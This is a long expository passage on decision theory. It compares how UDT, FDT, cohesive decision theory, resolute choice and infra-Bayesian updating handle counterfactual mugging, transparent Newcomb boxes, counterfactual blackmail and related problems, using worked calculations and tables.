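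Choosing $20 both times is best, but a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to do so. Suppose the coin lands heads, and let s be the agent's prior probability that it would choose $20 on tails. If it treats its two answers as independent, choosing $20 is worth 20s dollars and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − s), so $20 is better only when s is above 1/3. An agent whose prior probability of choosing $20 is 0.2 for each coin result values the $20 choice at $4 and the $10 choice at $8. It therefore chooses $10 however the coin lands, which confirms its prior belief that it was unlikely to choose $20.

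It can do even worse if its prior assigns probability 0.8 to choosing $20 on heads but only 0.2 to choosing $20 on tails. On heads, it expects a tails answer of $10, so it chooses $10 to match. On tails, it expects a heads answer of $20, so it chooses $20 to match. Its two answers differ, so it gets nothing either way.

UDT 1.1 compares complete policies, so it has no need to guess what it would do on the other side.

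| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | What the agent receives, however the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

Whether UDT 1.0 fails in this example depends on the agent's prior. An agent that believes its two answers are perfectly correlated compares $20 with $10 and chooses correctly, so a designer could repair the example by supplying a suitable prior. But the agent would then have to start with the right beliefs about its own answers, when the rule is meant to work out what those answers should be. Dai published the change to whole policies in February 2010 as a bug fix.

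A UDT 1.0 agent that treats its answers as independent can still choose well when it has a choice on both branches. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Paying on tails adds $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 to the prior value whatever the agent does on heads, and the same is true in reverse, so the agent pays on both branches. In the coin game, however, the value of choosing $20 on one side can be anything from $0 to $20, depending on the agent's choice on the other.

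### How good the predictor has to be

Dai's agent examines Omega's prediction procedure instead of assuming that Omega is infallible. It pays if answering "pay" makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. If Omega is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, paying is the better policy when q is above 0.505. At q = 0.6, which is not much better than guessing, paying has an expected value of $2,950 and refusing has an expected value of $2,000.

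Using a single accuracy figure assumes that Omega is equally good at recognising payers and refusers. Let h be the probability that it predicts payment when the agent is a payer, and f the probability that it predicts payment when the agent is a refuser. Paying is then better when 5,000h − 50 > 5,000f, or h − f > 0.01. If Omega predicted that everybody would pay, it would be right about every payer, but h and f would both be 1, so the agent should keep its $100.

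### Why the agent must make both changes

UDT differs from the standard theories in what the agent chooses and what it conditions on. MacDermott and colleagues find that an agent needs both changes to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act.

Mechanised causal graphs give each variable an extra node for the mechanism that produces its value. For the agent's decision D, this node is the agent's decision rule, D̃. A prediction of what the agent will do depends on D̃, because a predictor studies how the agent decides. The standard theories select D and condition on the observation, while an updateless theory selects D̃ without conditioning on it.

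The table applies the four combinations to the mugging, using a causal theory and a perfect predictor.

| What the agent selects | If it conditions on "tails" | If it does not condition |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so it refuses | Paying costs $50 on average and gains nothing, so it refuses |
| The decision rule | The rule of paying is worth −$100, so it refuses | The rule of paying is worth $4,950, so it pays |

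The bottom-left cell is the earlier case, where ranking policies makes no difference because the agent still conditions on the coin. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting a policy makes a difference to an agent that still conditions on what it observes.

The top-right cell fails because intervening on the act alone cuts the act's connection to the rule that normally produces it. Omega's prediction doesn't change, so the heads branch, though still in the calculation, has the same payoff whether or not the agent hands over $100.

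An evidential agent also can't solve the problem just by ignoring the observation, though for a different reason. Handing over $100 happens only on tails, so an agent that conditions on "I hand over $100" also conditions on tails. UDT 1.0 avoids this by conditioning on the fact that the algorithm would answer "pay" to the input "tails", which can be true even when the coin lands heads.

### Functional decision theory

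*Functional Decision Theory* belongs on the updateless side of this division. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two calculators give the same answer to the same sum, though neither causes the other's answer. Similarly, an agent and a predictor's accurate model of it give the same answer to the same question. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it therefore imagines the model's answer changing too.

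If F is the agent's decision function, the rule in *Functional Decision Theory* comes to this:

FDT: perform the act a with the highest E[U | do(F(o) = a)].

The observation appears only inside F. When a CDT agent sees something new, it conditions its model on the observation, whereas an FDT agent changes which output it imagines setting. FDT has the same form as UDT 1.0, except that it uses an intervention instead of conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, and that this matters in certain problems with several agents.

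MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causation, in which an algorithm's output affects everything that depends logically on it. Separating the two gives six theories. In the table, "updateful" means the theory conditions on what the agent observes.

| Theory | Transparent boxes, large box full | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|
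| EDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| CDT | Takes both | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | Takes one | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Defects |
| FDT | Takes one | Cooperates |

The results for the transparent boxes depend only on whether the theory conditions on the observation. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player observes anything before choosing, so the results depend only on how the theory connects the agent to the copy. The mugging divides the theories in the same way as the transparent boxes, provided that Omega's prediction depends on the agent's decision rule. An agent using updateful FDT, for instance, refuses to pay. It recognises that its answer determines the prediction, but it has already ruled out the branch where the prediction matters.

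Agents that follow FDT, updateless EDT or UDT all pay Omega, but FDT has a practical difficulty that the evidential theories avoid. It requires a model of what would change if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give, which is logically impossible. *Functional Decision Theory* describes learning such dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the area. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, because it seems to disagree with FDT only about cases that philosophers doubt are well defined. Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT, and neither theory is defined precisely enough to settle the matter.

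### Refusing blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein examine what an agent gains by becoming updateless while still reasoning about causes as CDT does. They use Counterfactual Blackmail, a simpler version of Retro Blackmail. The researcher again has a virus and will release it only if confident that the program would pay to prevent the damage. In this version, the researcher predicts perfectly, and the program cannot rewrite itself after the researcher obtains its code.

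Once the virus is out, a CDT program pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless CDT program compares policies instead. With a policy of paying, it would lose $100 million because the researcher would release the virus, while with a policy of refusing, it would lose nothing because the researcher wouldn't release the virus. So it adopts the policy of refusing, and would refuse even if it saw that the virus was active.

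Refusing can be the better policy even when prediction is imperfect. Suppose the researcher always blackmails a program that would pay, and with probability m mistakenly blackmails one that would refuse. Refusing then costs $150 million times m on average, which is less than the $100 million cost of paying if m is below two thirds. As with the transparent boxes, the policy changes the chance of facing the bad situation.

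Game theorists usually exclude plans like this. They require a plan to be subgame perfect, meaning it must remain the best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points that the plan itself makes unlikely. Refusing after the virus is out fails this requirement, which abramdemski and JoshuaFox say UDT is partly meant to remove. A response that would hurt the agent can be worth including in a plan if the plan ensures that the agent will rarely have to make it.

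Updateless CDT still gives in to Retro Blackmail, because the program regards the researcher's copy of its original code as causally separate from itself and so concludes that no policy it adopts can affect the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent must both select policies and account for the logical effects of its algorithm.

The same limit applies to the mugging. An updateless CDT agent pays if it regards its decision rule as a cause of Omega's prediction, as it is in the mechanised graphs. If it believes it cannot influence Omega's scan, then even before the toss it sees paying as a 50% chance of losing $100. Ranking policies by the prior stops the agent from changing its mind when it hears "tails", but a CDT agent still changes its mind once the scan is over.

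### Cohesive and resolute choice

Philosophers have proposed similar rules, and these differ over where the plan comes from. The rule that tells agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, which Meacham used against the Binding Principle, is his cohesive decision theory. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, by their cohesive expected utility:

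CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here CS is a strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows CS, and iu(w) is the value it initially assigns to w. The theory has causal and evidential versions, depending on which kind of supposition is used.

"Initial credence" can mean several things. Taken literally, it refers to the first beliefs the agent ever had, but Meacham finds it arbitrary to give those special authority. He prefers the agent's ur-prior, the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with another option, using the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

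He also gives a version for agents that are unsure what their initial credences were. Such an agent keeps its current utilities and averages the expected utility of each option over the possible initial credences, weighted by their probability. Suppose the mugged agent is 80% confident that it began with a credence of 0.5 in heads, which makes paying worth $4,950, and 20% confident that it began with 0.001, which makes paying worth −$89.90. The average is about $3,942, so the agent pays.

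Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), requires the agent to have actually made a plan. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the time and later carries it out because of that earlier decision, even if a fresh assessment would favour something else. Meacham contrasts this with his own cohesive decision theory, which requires no plans, foresight, willpower or earlier commitment. He notes that McClennen's approach can also be stricter. If Eve has planned to stop eating the apple at some point, resolute choice obliges her to stop, whereas cohesive decision theory only permits her to.

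| Theory | Source of the probabilities in the plan | Verdict on Nesov's agent |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | The prior built into the agent's algorithm | Pay |
| Cohesive decision theory | The agent's initial credences, its ur-prior, or those of an ideal subject | Pay, if these treat the coin as fair |
| Resolute choice | The agent's credences when it adopted the plan | No plan to carry out |

If Omega had explained the rules a week before the toss, a resolute agent would have planned to pay and would now pay. Nesov's agent had no warning, so resolute choice by itself gives it no reason to pay. The theories can also conflict when the agent does have a plan. Suppose it first hears of the deal after strong evidence has reduced its credence in heads to 0.5%, below the threshold of 1/101. A resolute agent will plan to refuse and then refuse, but a cohesive agent whose ur-prior treats the coin as fair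 will pay.

People have asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial credences instead of current ones. He replies that this objection is hard to state without begging the question. A critic who defines "reasonable" as maximising expected utility by the agent's present beliefs has already assumed standard decision theory. Meacham would instead judge a theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct. That test helps him with Eve, whose expulsion almost everyone finds disastrous, but it helps less with Omega, because intuitions about paying are divided. The dynamic consistency of these agents is also weak support for his view, because an agent that uses the same ranking of plans before and after the toss would be consistent even if the ranking were a bad one.

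Meacham also admits that his theory has counterintuitive results. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. The theory evaluates each strategy assuming that she will follow it, so her doubts about her self-control don't count. UDT 1.1 makes the same assumption about policies. This is risky for a person, who may not follow the strategy, but seems harmless for a program that reliably follows its policy.

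### How a policy uses evidence

An agent that stops conditioning can still use what it sees, because a policy is a function of observations, and a good policy makes full use of them. Meacham notes that in his own theory, the agent's current credences don't affect how strategies are ranked, but the chosen strategy uses them, among other inputs, to select an act.

Dai illustrates it with an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, and it aims to maximise its expected total score. The AI never explicitly conditions on the earlier draws. It looks for the best function from the colours drawn so far to a prediction, and finds that it should state the proportion of red balls among those remaining. After one red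 ball, for example, it states 4/9.

A Bayesian would make the same predictions. These predictions give each of the 252 possible orders of colours a probability of 1/252, so the score is always about −7.98, while an agent that ignored the draws and said 0.5 every time would score −10. Bayesian updating and choosing a whole policy from the prior agree here because each prediction earns its own score and affects neither the draws nor the scores of the other predictions. As with the farmer's forecasts, the policy's value is a sum of separate terms, and the best policy maximises each one.

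The algorithm can often take a shortcut with the same effect as conditioning. It can leave out any possible world that never gives it its current input, provided nothing in that world depends logically on its answer to that input, because such a world adds the same value to every option. In the mugging, when the coin lands tails, it can't leave out the heads world, because Omega's payment there depends on its answer to "tails".

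Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as if it had conditioned on everything it observed, and usually that is the best policy. But an agent that conditions can't always imitate one that selects policies.

The same policy can include both kinds of behaviour. Suppose Omega's predicting machine works with probability 0.9, independently of the coin, and Omega truthfully tells you whether the machine works before asking for the $100. If the machine works, Omega pays you on heads only if you would have paid after hearing "tails" and "working". If it is broken, Omega pays you $10,000 on heads with probability 0.5, whatever your policy.

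| On "tails" and "working" | On "tails" and "broken" | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $4,700 |
| Pay | Refuse | $4,705 |
| Refuse | Pay | $245 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $250 |

The best policy is to pay only when the machine works, so an updateless agent pays if it hears "working". If it hears "broken", it keeps its $100, as a conditioning agent would, because its answer no longer affects what happens on heads.

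## Updating while keeping the value of the other branch

An agent that follows UDT 1.1 pays Omega because hearing "tails" never changes the weights it gives the two branches. An agent can update on the announcement and still pay, as long as the update keeps some record of the $10,000 it would have received on heads.

### Probability as a measure of concern

An expected-utility calculation multiplies the probability of each possible world by the utility of what happens there, and only the product affects the choice. An agent that halved the weight of heads but doubled the utility of every outcome on heads would make the same decisions as before. So we can't tell from its choices alone whether a probability like 0.5 describes what it believes or what it values. Wei Dai has explored the second reading, in which a probability measures how much the agent cares about a possible world.

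On this reading, conditioning changes how much the agent cares about each branch. When it hears "tails" and sets the probability of heads to zero, it stops caring about what happens on heads. We earlier traced the mugged agent's reversal to its beliefs and the hyperbolic discounter's to its desires, but if probabilities are degrees of concern, both reversals come from desires. That makes the mugged agent's reversal harder to excuse, because someone who now cares equally about two branches has no reason to welcome caring about only one of them later.

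The reading is most natural for someone who thinks that every possible world exists, because then there is somebody in the heads branch to care about. But Nesov's coin lands the same way in practically all worlds, so an agent that pays for the sake of heads cares about something it knows to be unreal. It also seems odd that a report about a coin should change what an agent values. A defender can reply that it shouldn't, so the agent should keep giving heads its old weight.

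### When the choice affects whether the chooser exists

Benja Fallenstein argued in 2014 that conditioning goes badly wrong when an agent's choice affects whether the agent making it exists. In the example, Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that harms you if you press it and does nothing else. Omega explains that one of two things has happened. Either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without giving you a button. (Fallenstein made the harm torture, but later agreed that losing $1 would have served as well.)

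Suppose that humanity's survival adds 1,000 to your utility and pressing subtracts 1. Survival and extinction are equally likely under the prior, and Omega predicts correctly 99% of the time.

| | If you would press | If you would not press |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that humanity survives and you get the button | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Prior probability that humanity dies out and you get the button | 0.005 | 0.495 |
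| Probability that humanity survived, given the button | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Posterior expected utility | 989 | 10 |
| Prior expected utility | 499.5 | 500 |

An agent that conditions on holding the button will press it, because people who press it almost always find that humanity survived. But the button has no effect on humanity. The agent's policy only affects which possible worlds contain a version of the agent that holds the button. Under the prior, pressing lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.5, which is the disutility of the harm times the probability of getting the button.

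Fallenstein also tried a weaker form of updating. The agent keeps the worlds where nobody holds the button but treats everything in them as worth zero, then maximises expected utility under the prior. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5, and not pressing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so this agent presses too. These scores are half the posterior values because the agent gets the button with probability 0.5 under either policy.

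Another defect of the gentler rule is that adding a constant to the utility of every outcome can change which action it recommends, which can't happen with ordinary expected utility. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button, and the resulting world is worth 5. The agent presses, since 5 is more than the zero it assigns to worlds where it doesn't exist. If we subtract 10 from every utility, the same world is worth −5, which is less than zero, so the agent doesn't press, although its preferences among outcomes haven't changed.

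A third proposal rules out a world only if no policy would have given you the button there. This rules out none of the worlds in the example, so the agent uses its prior and doesn't press the button. Fallenstein found this ad hoc, because which worlds remain could depend on which acts we list as available, and concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general.

That conclusion is too strong for some agents. A CDT agent uses a single probability that humanity survived to assess both options. Pressing leaves it worse off by 1 either way, so it doesn't press. The problem arises only when an agent gives each option its own posterior. In the mugging, tails has probability 0.5 whatever the agent's policy, so the button case gives an agent that refuses to pay Omega no direct reason to change its policy. But it does show that an evidential agent can't treat Omega's coin as the only case where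 conditioning is unsafe.

### Caring less about the lost branch

In reply to Fallenstein, Dai asked whether an agent might give partial weight to the worlds it isn't in. Suppose that after hearing "tails", the agent values a dollar on heads at w times a dollar on tails. Paying is worth 10,000w − 100 dollars to it, so it pays when w is above 0.01.

Dai gives an example in which the prize is only $101. A fully updateless agent still pays because it could win slightly more than it could lose, but an agent that discounts the lost branch even a little refuses.

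| Weight w on the lost branch | Value of paying, prize $10,000 | Value of paying, prize $101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 0.01 | $0 | −$98.99 |
| 0.5 | $4,900 | −$49.50 |
| 1 | $9,900 | $1 |

The threshold of 0.01 matches the EDT agent's credence threshold of 1/101, because a credence of 1/101 is odds of 1 to 100. An agent that cares about heads 1% as much as about tails acts as if it thought heads were 1% as likely. An unreliable predictor raises the threshold here too. If Omega is right with probability 0.75, w has to exceed 0.02.

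A very low weight on the other branch is enough to make the agent pay in Nesov's version, but partial caring doesn't make the agent dynamically consistent. With w = 0.1 and a prize of $500, paying is worth 0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $100 = $200 before the toss. After "tails" it is worth 0.1 × $500 − $100 = −$50, so the agent changes its mind. Before the toss, it would have spent up to $200 to prevent this change. Such reversals occur whenever the prize is between 1 and 1/w times the payment. This range shrinks as w rises and disappears only at w = 1.

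Dai also suggested splitting the utility function into an altruistic part that ignores the update and a selfish part that follows it. Such an agent might pay if the $10,000 would go to famine relief, but it refuses if it would keep the money itself. The split has some appeal because an agent's selfish concern seems to be for whoever it turns out to be, and Dai thought that selfish values were a difficulty for full updatelessness. In Nesov's problem, though, the prize is the agent's own, so the agent still plans to pay and then refuses.

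### Recording what the other branch was worth

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel found a way to update that keeps the off-branch value exactly. They developed it as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose world is too complicated to model in full. Such an agent might know that every second digit of a sequence is zero and know nothing about the others. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions that fit what it knows, and it assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It ranks policies by their lowest expected utility over the set.

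Suppose one distribution in the set gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. If the agent conditioned each separately, it would forget that the first had given the evidence 50 times the probability. Kosoy and Appel therefore omit the rescaling step of conditioning, so the first distribution keeps a total weight of 0.5 and the second keeps 0.01. But the second then tends to look like the worst case merely because so little of its weight remains. Most of the second distribution's expected utility came from possibilities that the evidence has excluded, so the agent has to keep track of that utility as well.

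A belief in this theory is a set of pairs (m, b). The unnormalised measure m gives weights to possible histories, and these need not sum to one. The number b is the expected utility accrued on branches that the agent has not observed. If U is the utility function, the agent values a policy at

min over (m, b) of [Σ m(h) × U(h) + b],

where the sum runs over the histories h that are still possible. On making an observation, the agent removes from m every history that the observation excludes and adds the weighted utility of those histories to b.

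Kosoy and Appel explain the need for b with an example that involves no predictor. The sides of the coin are swapped here. You see a fair coin land and then name a side. You may be playing either of two games, and you have no probabilities for them. In the matching game, you get 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversed game, you get 0.5 on heads whatever you name, while on tails you get 1 for naming heads and 0 for naming tails.

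| Policy | Matching game | Reversed game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name heads | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first policy is best. Now the coin lands tails. If you look only at what you can still win, naming either side gets you 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so you're indifferent. With the record, b is 0.5 for the matching game and 0.25 for the reversed game, because you would have named heads on heads. Naming heads now gives totals of 0.5 in the matching game and 0.75 in the reversed game, and naming tails gives 1 and 0.25. The worst case is 0.5 for heads and 0.25 for tails, the same as before the toss.

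Kosoy and Appel prove that this agreement holds in general. If one way of continuing looks better than another after the update, it also looks better from the start, as long as what the agent does on the other branches stays the same.

A reader asked why the earlier judgement should count as correct and the later indifference as a mistake. Kosoy answered that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent's present beliefs to follow from its past ones either. She sides with the prior because the guarantees she wants from a learning agent concern how well it does as judged from the beginning. She allowed that an earlier self may sometimes have grounds to trust the later one's reasoning over its own. Her argument gives a designer a reason to want b, but it gives no reason to a refuser who doesn't share the designer's aim.

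### The mugging after tails

In the mugging, what happens on heads depends on the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace the environment that depends on the policy with a set of environments, each with a fixed prediction built in. They add a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever acts against the built-in prediction. An agent that judges each policy by its worst case then ignores every environment that would mispredict it, because infinite reward is never the worst case, and considers only the environment whose prediction is right.

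There are two environments, one that predicts payment and one that predicts refusal. Both give tails a weight of 0.5. After the agent hears "tails", b is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 in the first environment and $0 in the second.

| Act on tails | Payment predicted | Refusal predicted | Worst case | Worst case if we leave out b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950 | Infinite | $4,950 | −$50 |
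| Refuse | Infinite | $0 | $0 | $0 |

So the agent pays, even though it has updated on "tails" and no longer gives any weight to histories in which the coin lands heads. It would refuse if it kept m but discarded b, the heads term in the sum that gives a policy its prior value. Ordinary conditioning drops this term.

The full theory puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and, after each update, shifts and rescales the whole set by the same amounts. Neither step changes which act is best. The theory also discards any pair that gives infinite reward on an unobserved branch, since b would otherwise become infinite. In the mugging, the agent can contradict a prediction only on tails, so the theory discards nothing. Kosoy and Appel list counterfactual mugging among the problems that their method solves as UDT does.

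The later paper *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* does not use the infinite reward. It measures outcomes as losses, with 0 for winning $10,000, 1 for handing over $100 and about 0.990 for getting nothing. If the agent acts against the prediction, the probability of that branch becomes zero, as it would for a logical contradiction, and the branch adds no loss. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 if Omega predicted payment and 0.495, all of it from heads, if Omega predicted refusal. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of 0 if Omega predicted payment and 0.990 if Omega predicted refusal. The worst cases are 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent pays.

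The agent would pay even if the rule weren't pessimistic. If contradicting a prediction were infinitely bad and the agent judged each choice by its best case, paying would still score $4,950 and refusing $0. Both versions make the agent consider only correct predictions, and b then adds the $5,000. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it lets her prove minimum levels of performance for a learning agent.

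The record also doesn't give an agent that refuses to pay a new reason to do so. Someone who thinks heads stopped mattering when the coin landed will say the agent should have thrown b away. The record's advantage is practical, because the agent can forget the details of the branches it has left behind and carry forward one number for each environment it is still considering. That number depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done on other branches, so the agent has to know both when it updates. Kosoy and Appel grant that real agents don't know everything they would have done on other branches.

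Because the value of a choice depends on other branches, this way of updating can also preserve a bad plan. In the earlier game, an agent chooses $10 or $20 on each side of a coin and gets nothing unless its two choices match. If it would have chosen $10 on heads, then on tails choosing $10 is worth $10 overall and choosing $20 is worth nothing. An agent that updates this way chooses $10 on tails, which is correct given what it would have done on heads. To reach $20 on both sides, it has to compare whole policies before the toss.

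### Why transparent boxes are harder

The infinite reward works only if a mispredicted agent has some chance of proving the prediction wrong. In the mugging, an agent that Omega wrongly expects to refuse can do this by paying when the coin lands tails, which happens half the time.

With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, the agent may never face the choice that would show the environment's prediction about it to be wrong. Suppose the agent would take only the large box if it saw that box full, but the environment has a built-in prediction that it would take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent takes the $1,000 from the small box.

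| On seeing the large box full | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two policies tie, so the method no longer recommends the one that would make the agent rich. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gets the same tie, and describes an agent that learns to expect an empty box whatever it does. The problem fails a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem fails this condition if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. Here, the agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one, and its policy differs from the better one only in what it would do if it did.

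Parfit's hitchhiker has the same difficulty, since someone whom the driver wrongly distrusts dies in the desert and never gets to pay. Blackmail doesn't have it, because an agent that would refuse to pay still receives the threat if the blackmailer expects it to pay, and can then prove the blackmailer wrong by refusing. According to Kosoy and Appel, a perfect predictor causes trouble when the agent accepts a local loss to make a good situation possible, but not when it accepts one to make a bad situation impossible.

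A small error rate in the predictor restores the right answer. If there is any chance that the large box is full despite a prediction of two boxes, the agent can contradict the prediction with positive probability, and a positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. In the version without infinite rewards, where contradicted branches vanish, the agent needs repeated rounds so that the chance of at least one contradiction builds up. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 63% over 100 rounds.

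For a perfect predictor, Kosoy and Appel need a stronger formalism. One option is to treat a contradiction with zero probability as if it had an infinitely small chance of occurring, so that the agent can still rule out the environment that mispredicts it. Another is to drop the fixed set of environments and assign a set of measures directly to each policy. They prove that the second approach reproduces UDT's choices whenever the agent knows how its environment depends on its policy. But it does so because the agent's model includes what each policy leads to, which is the information UDT starts from. The simpler method of building predictions into ordinary environments is enough for the mugging.

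### Risks already borne

Economists argued about the value of unrealised branches long before anyone discussed Omega, because they were studying agents whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Peter Hammond showed that an agent must maximise expected utility if it is dynamically consistent and ignores what would have happened on branches it has left. Anyone who defends other preferences therefore has to give up one of these two properties.

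Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave up the second. He argued that a risk an agent has borne, but which didn't come about, is gone only in the sense that the agent has consumed it, and that it can still affect what the agent does next.

His best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

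Suppose the mother values the arrangement at 1 + p(1 − p), where p is the daughter's overall chance of getting the treat. Giving the treat to either child outright is then worth 1, and a fair toss is worth 1.25. If she ignored the toss she has already made, she would compare 1 with 1.25 and toss again, and she would face the same comparison after every toss. If she counts it, giving the treat to the winner completes a procedure in which the daughter's chance was 0.5, which is worth 1.25. Tossing again only when the daughter wins would reduce the daughter's chance to 0.25 and be worth about 1.19, so the mother does best by keeping to the first result.

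Like the agent in the mugging, the mother abandons a good plan if she considers only what can still happen, and keeps to it if she also considers the branch that didn't occur. But how much she values one outcome depends on how likely the other was, so her own preferences link the branches, whereas Omega links them in the mugging.

Machina's argument doesn't imply that the mugged agent should pay. By the time the mother hands over the treat, the risk she has borne is fixed, and she can't change the chance her son had. If the mugged agent likewise treats the heads payoff as fixed, it does better by refusing. It favours paying only if it treats that payoff as depending on what it does now.

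The mother can also say that a treat her daughter won in a fair toss is a different outcome from one the girl was simply given, and that she values fairness for its own sake. Her son really had a chance, which is a fact about the actual world. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate over dynamic inconsistency has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, and extend it to preferences for fairness. A payer could likewise claim to value having been someone who would have won $10,000, but may not want this defence because it would make paying a matter of taste.

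### Ambiguity and the choice of priors

Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules preserve plans in a different way. In their version of the Ellsberg urn, black has a probability of 1/3 and red has a probability anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12. When yellow also pays, an agent that conditions all its priors abandons its plan to bet on red once it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

Their remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. Which ones the agent keeps depends on its preferences, what it has learned, the choice it faced and the plan it made. If yellow pays, the agent could keep only the priors that make red at least as likely as black. After it learns that the ball isn't yellow, a $1 bet on red is worth at least $1/2, compared with $4/9 for black, so it keeps to its plan of betting on red. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black, and it could keep only the priors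 that make red no more likely than black. The agent ends up with different beliefs about the same ball, depending on what yellow would have paid.

The infra-Bayesian update leads to the same choices and keeps every prior. Let r be the probability of red, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − r. If yellow would have paid $1, then b is 2/3 − r after the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. A bet on red is worth r + (2/3 − r) = $2/3 under every prior, while a bet on black is worth 1 − r, which may be as low as $7/12, so the agent bets on red. If yellow would have paid nothing, b is zero. The bet on red is then worth at least $1/4 and the bet on black at least $1/3, so the agent bets on black. The bets had these same values before the agent learned anything.

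A third approach avoids the conflict by requiring an agent's set of priors to be rectangular. This means the set must contain every combination of a probability the agent allows for the event with a probability it allows given the event. The agent can then plan one step at a time without considering outcomes that have been ruled out. For the urn, the enlarged set would include a prior that combines the lowest probability of yellow, 1/4, with the lowest probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow, 3/7. The value of the bet on red or yellow falls from $2/3 to 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/7, or about $0.571, while the value of the bet on black or yellow stays at about $0.583. The agent now plans to bet on black and does so. It is consistent, but only because its beliefs no longer reflect the fact that exactly 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow.

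Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) look for a similar condition in the smooth ambiguity model, another theory of how agents deal with unknown odds. They find that such an agent can be dynamically consistent while ignoring unrealised branches, but in fewer situations than one might expect.

Selecting or restricting priors would not make the mugged agent pay. It has only one prior, in which the coin is fair, so there is nothing to select from or restrict. Even if it had many priors about the coin, after conditioning on tails it would value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0 under every one of them. The number b helps because it still includes the heads payoff after the update and has a different value for each prediction Omega might have made.

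## Agents that update and pay because they may be Omega's simulation

Another argument for paying relies on ordinary conditioning and gives no value to a branch the agent has ruled out. According to this argument, an agent that hears "tails" often can't rule out heads.

Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulation. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy of you, tells it that the coin landed tails, asks it for $100, and pays you $10,000 if it agrees. The copy has to hear exactly what you would hear on tails, or its answer would be a poor guide to yours. So somebody hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands. (Inside the simulation the announcement is false, so Omega's honesty can cover only what it tells the real person.)

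| Who hears "tails" | How the coin landed | Credence | What paying causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | Tails | 0.5 | The real person loses $100 |
| The simulated copy | Heads | 0.5 | The real person gains $10,000 |

Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. Updating on the announcement leaves the agent's credence in heads at 0.5, because the announcement was equally likely on heads and on tails. Even a CDT agent pays, because if it is the simulation, its answer causes Omega to hand over the money. This includes a CDT agent that refused to bind itself to pay once Omega had scanned it, since it may now be the simulation Omega is running from that scan.

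The usual verdict that CDT and EDT refuse to pay therefore tacitly assumes, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox note, that the agent gives no probability to being inside Omega's simulation.

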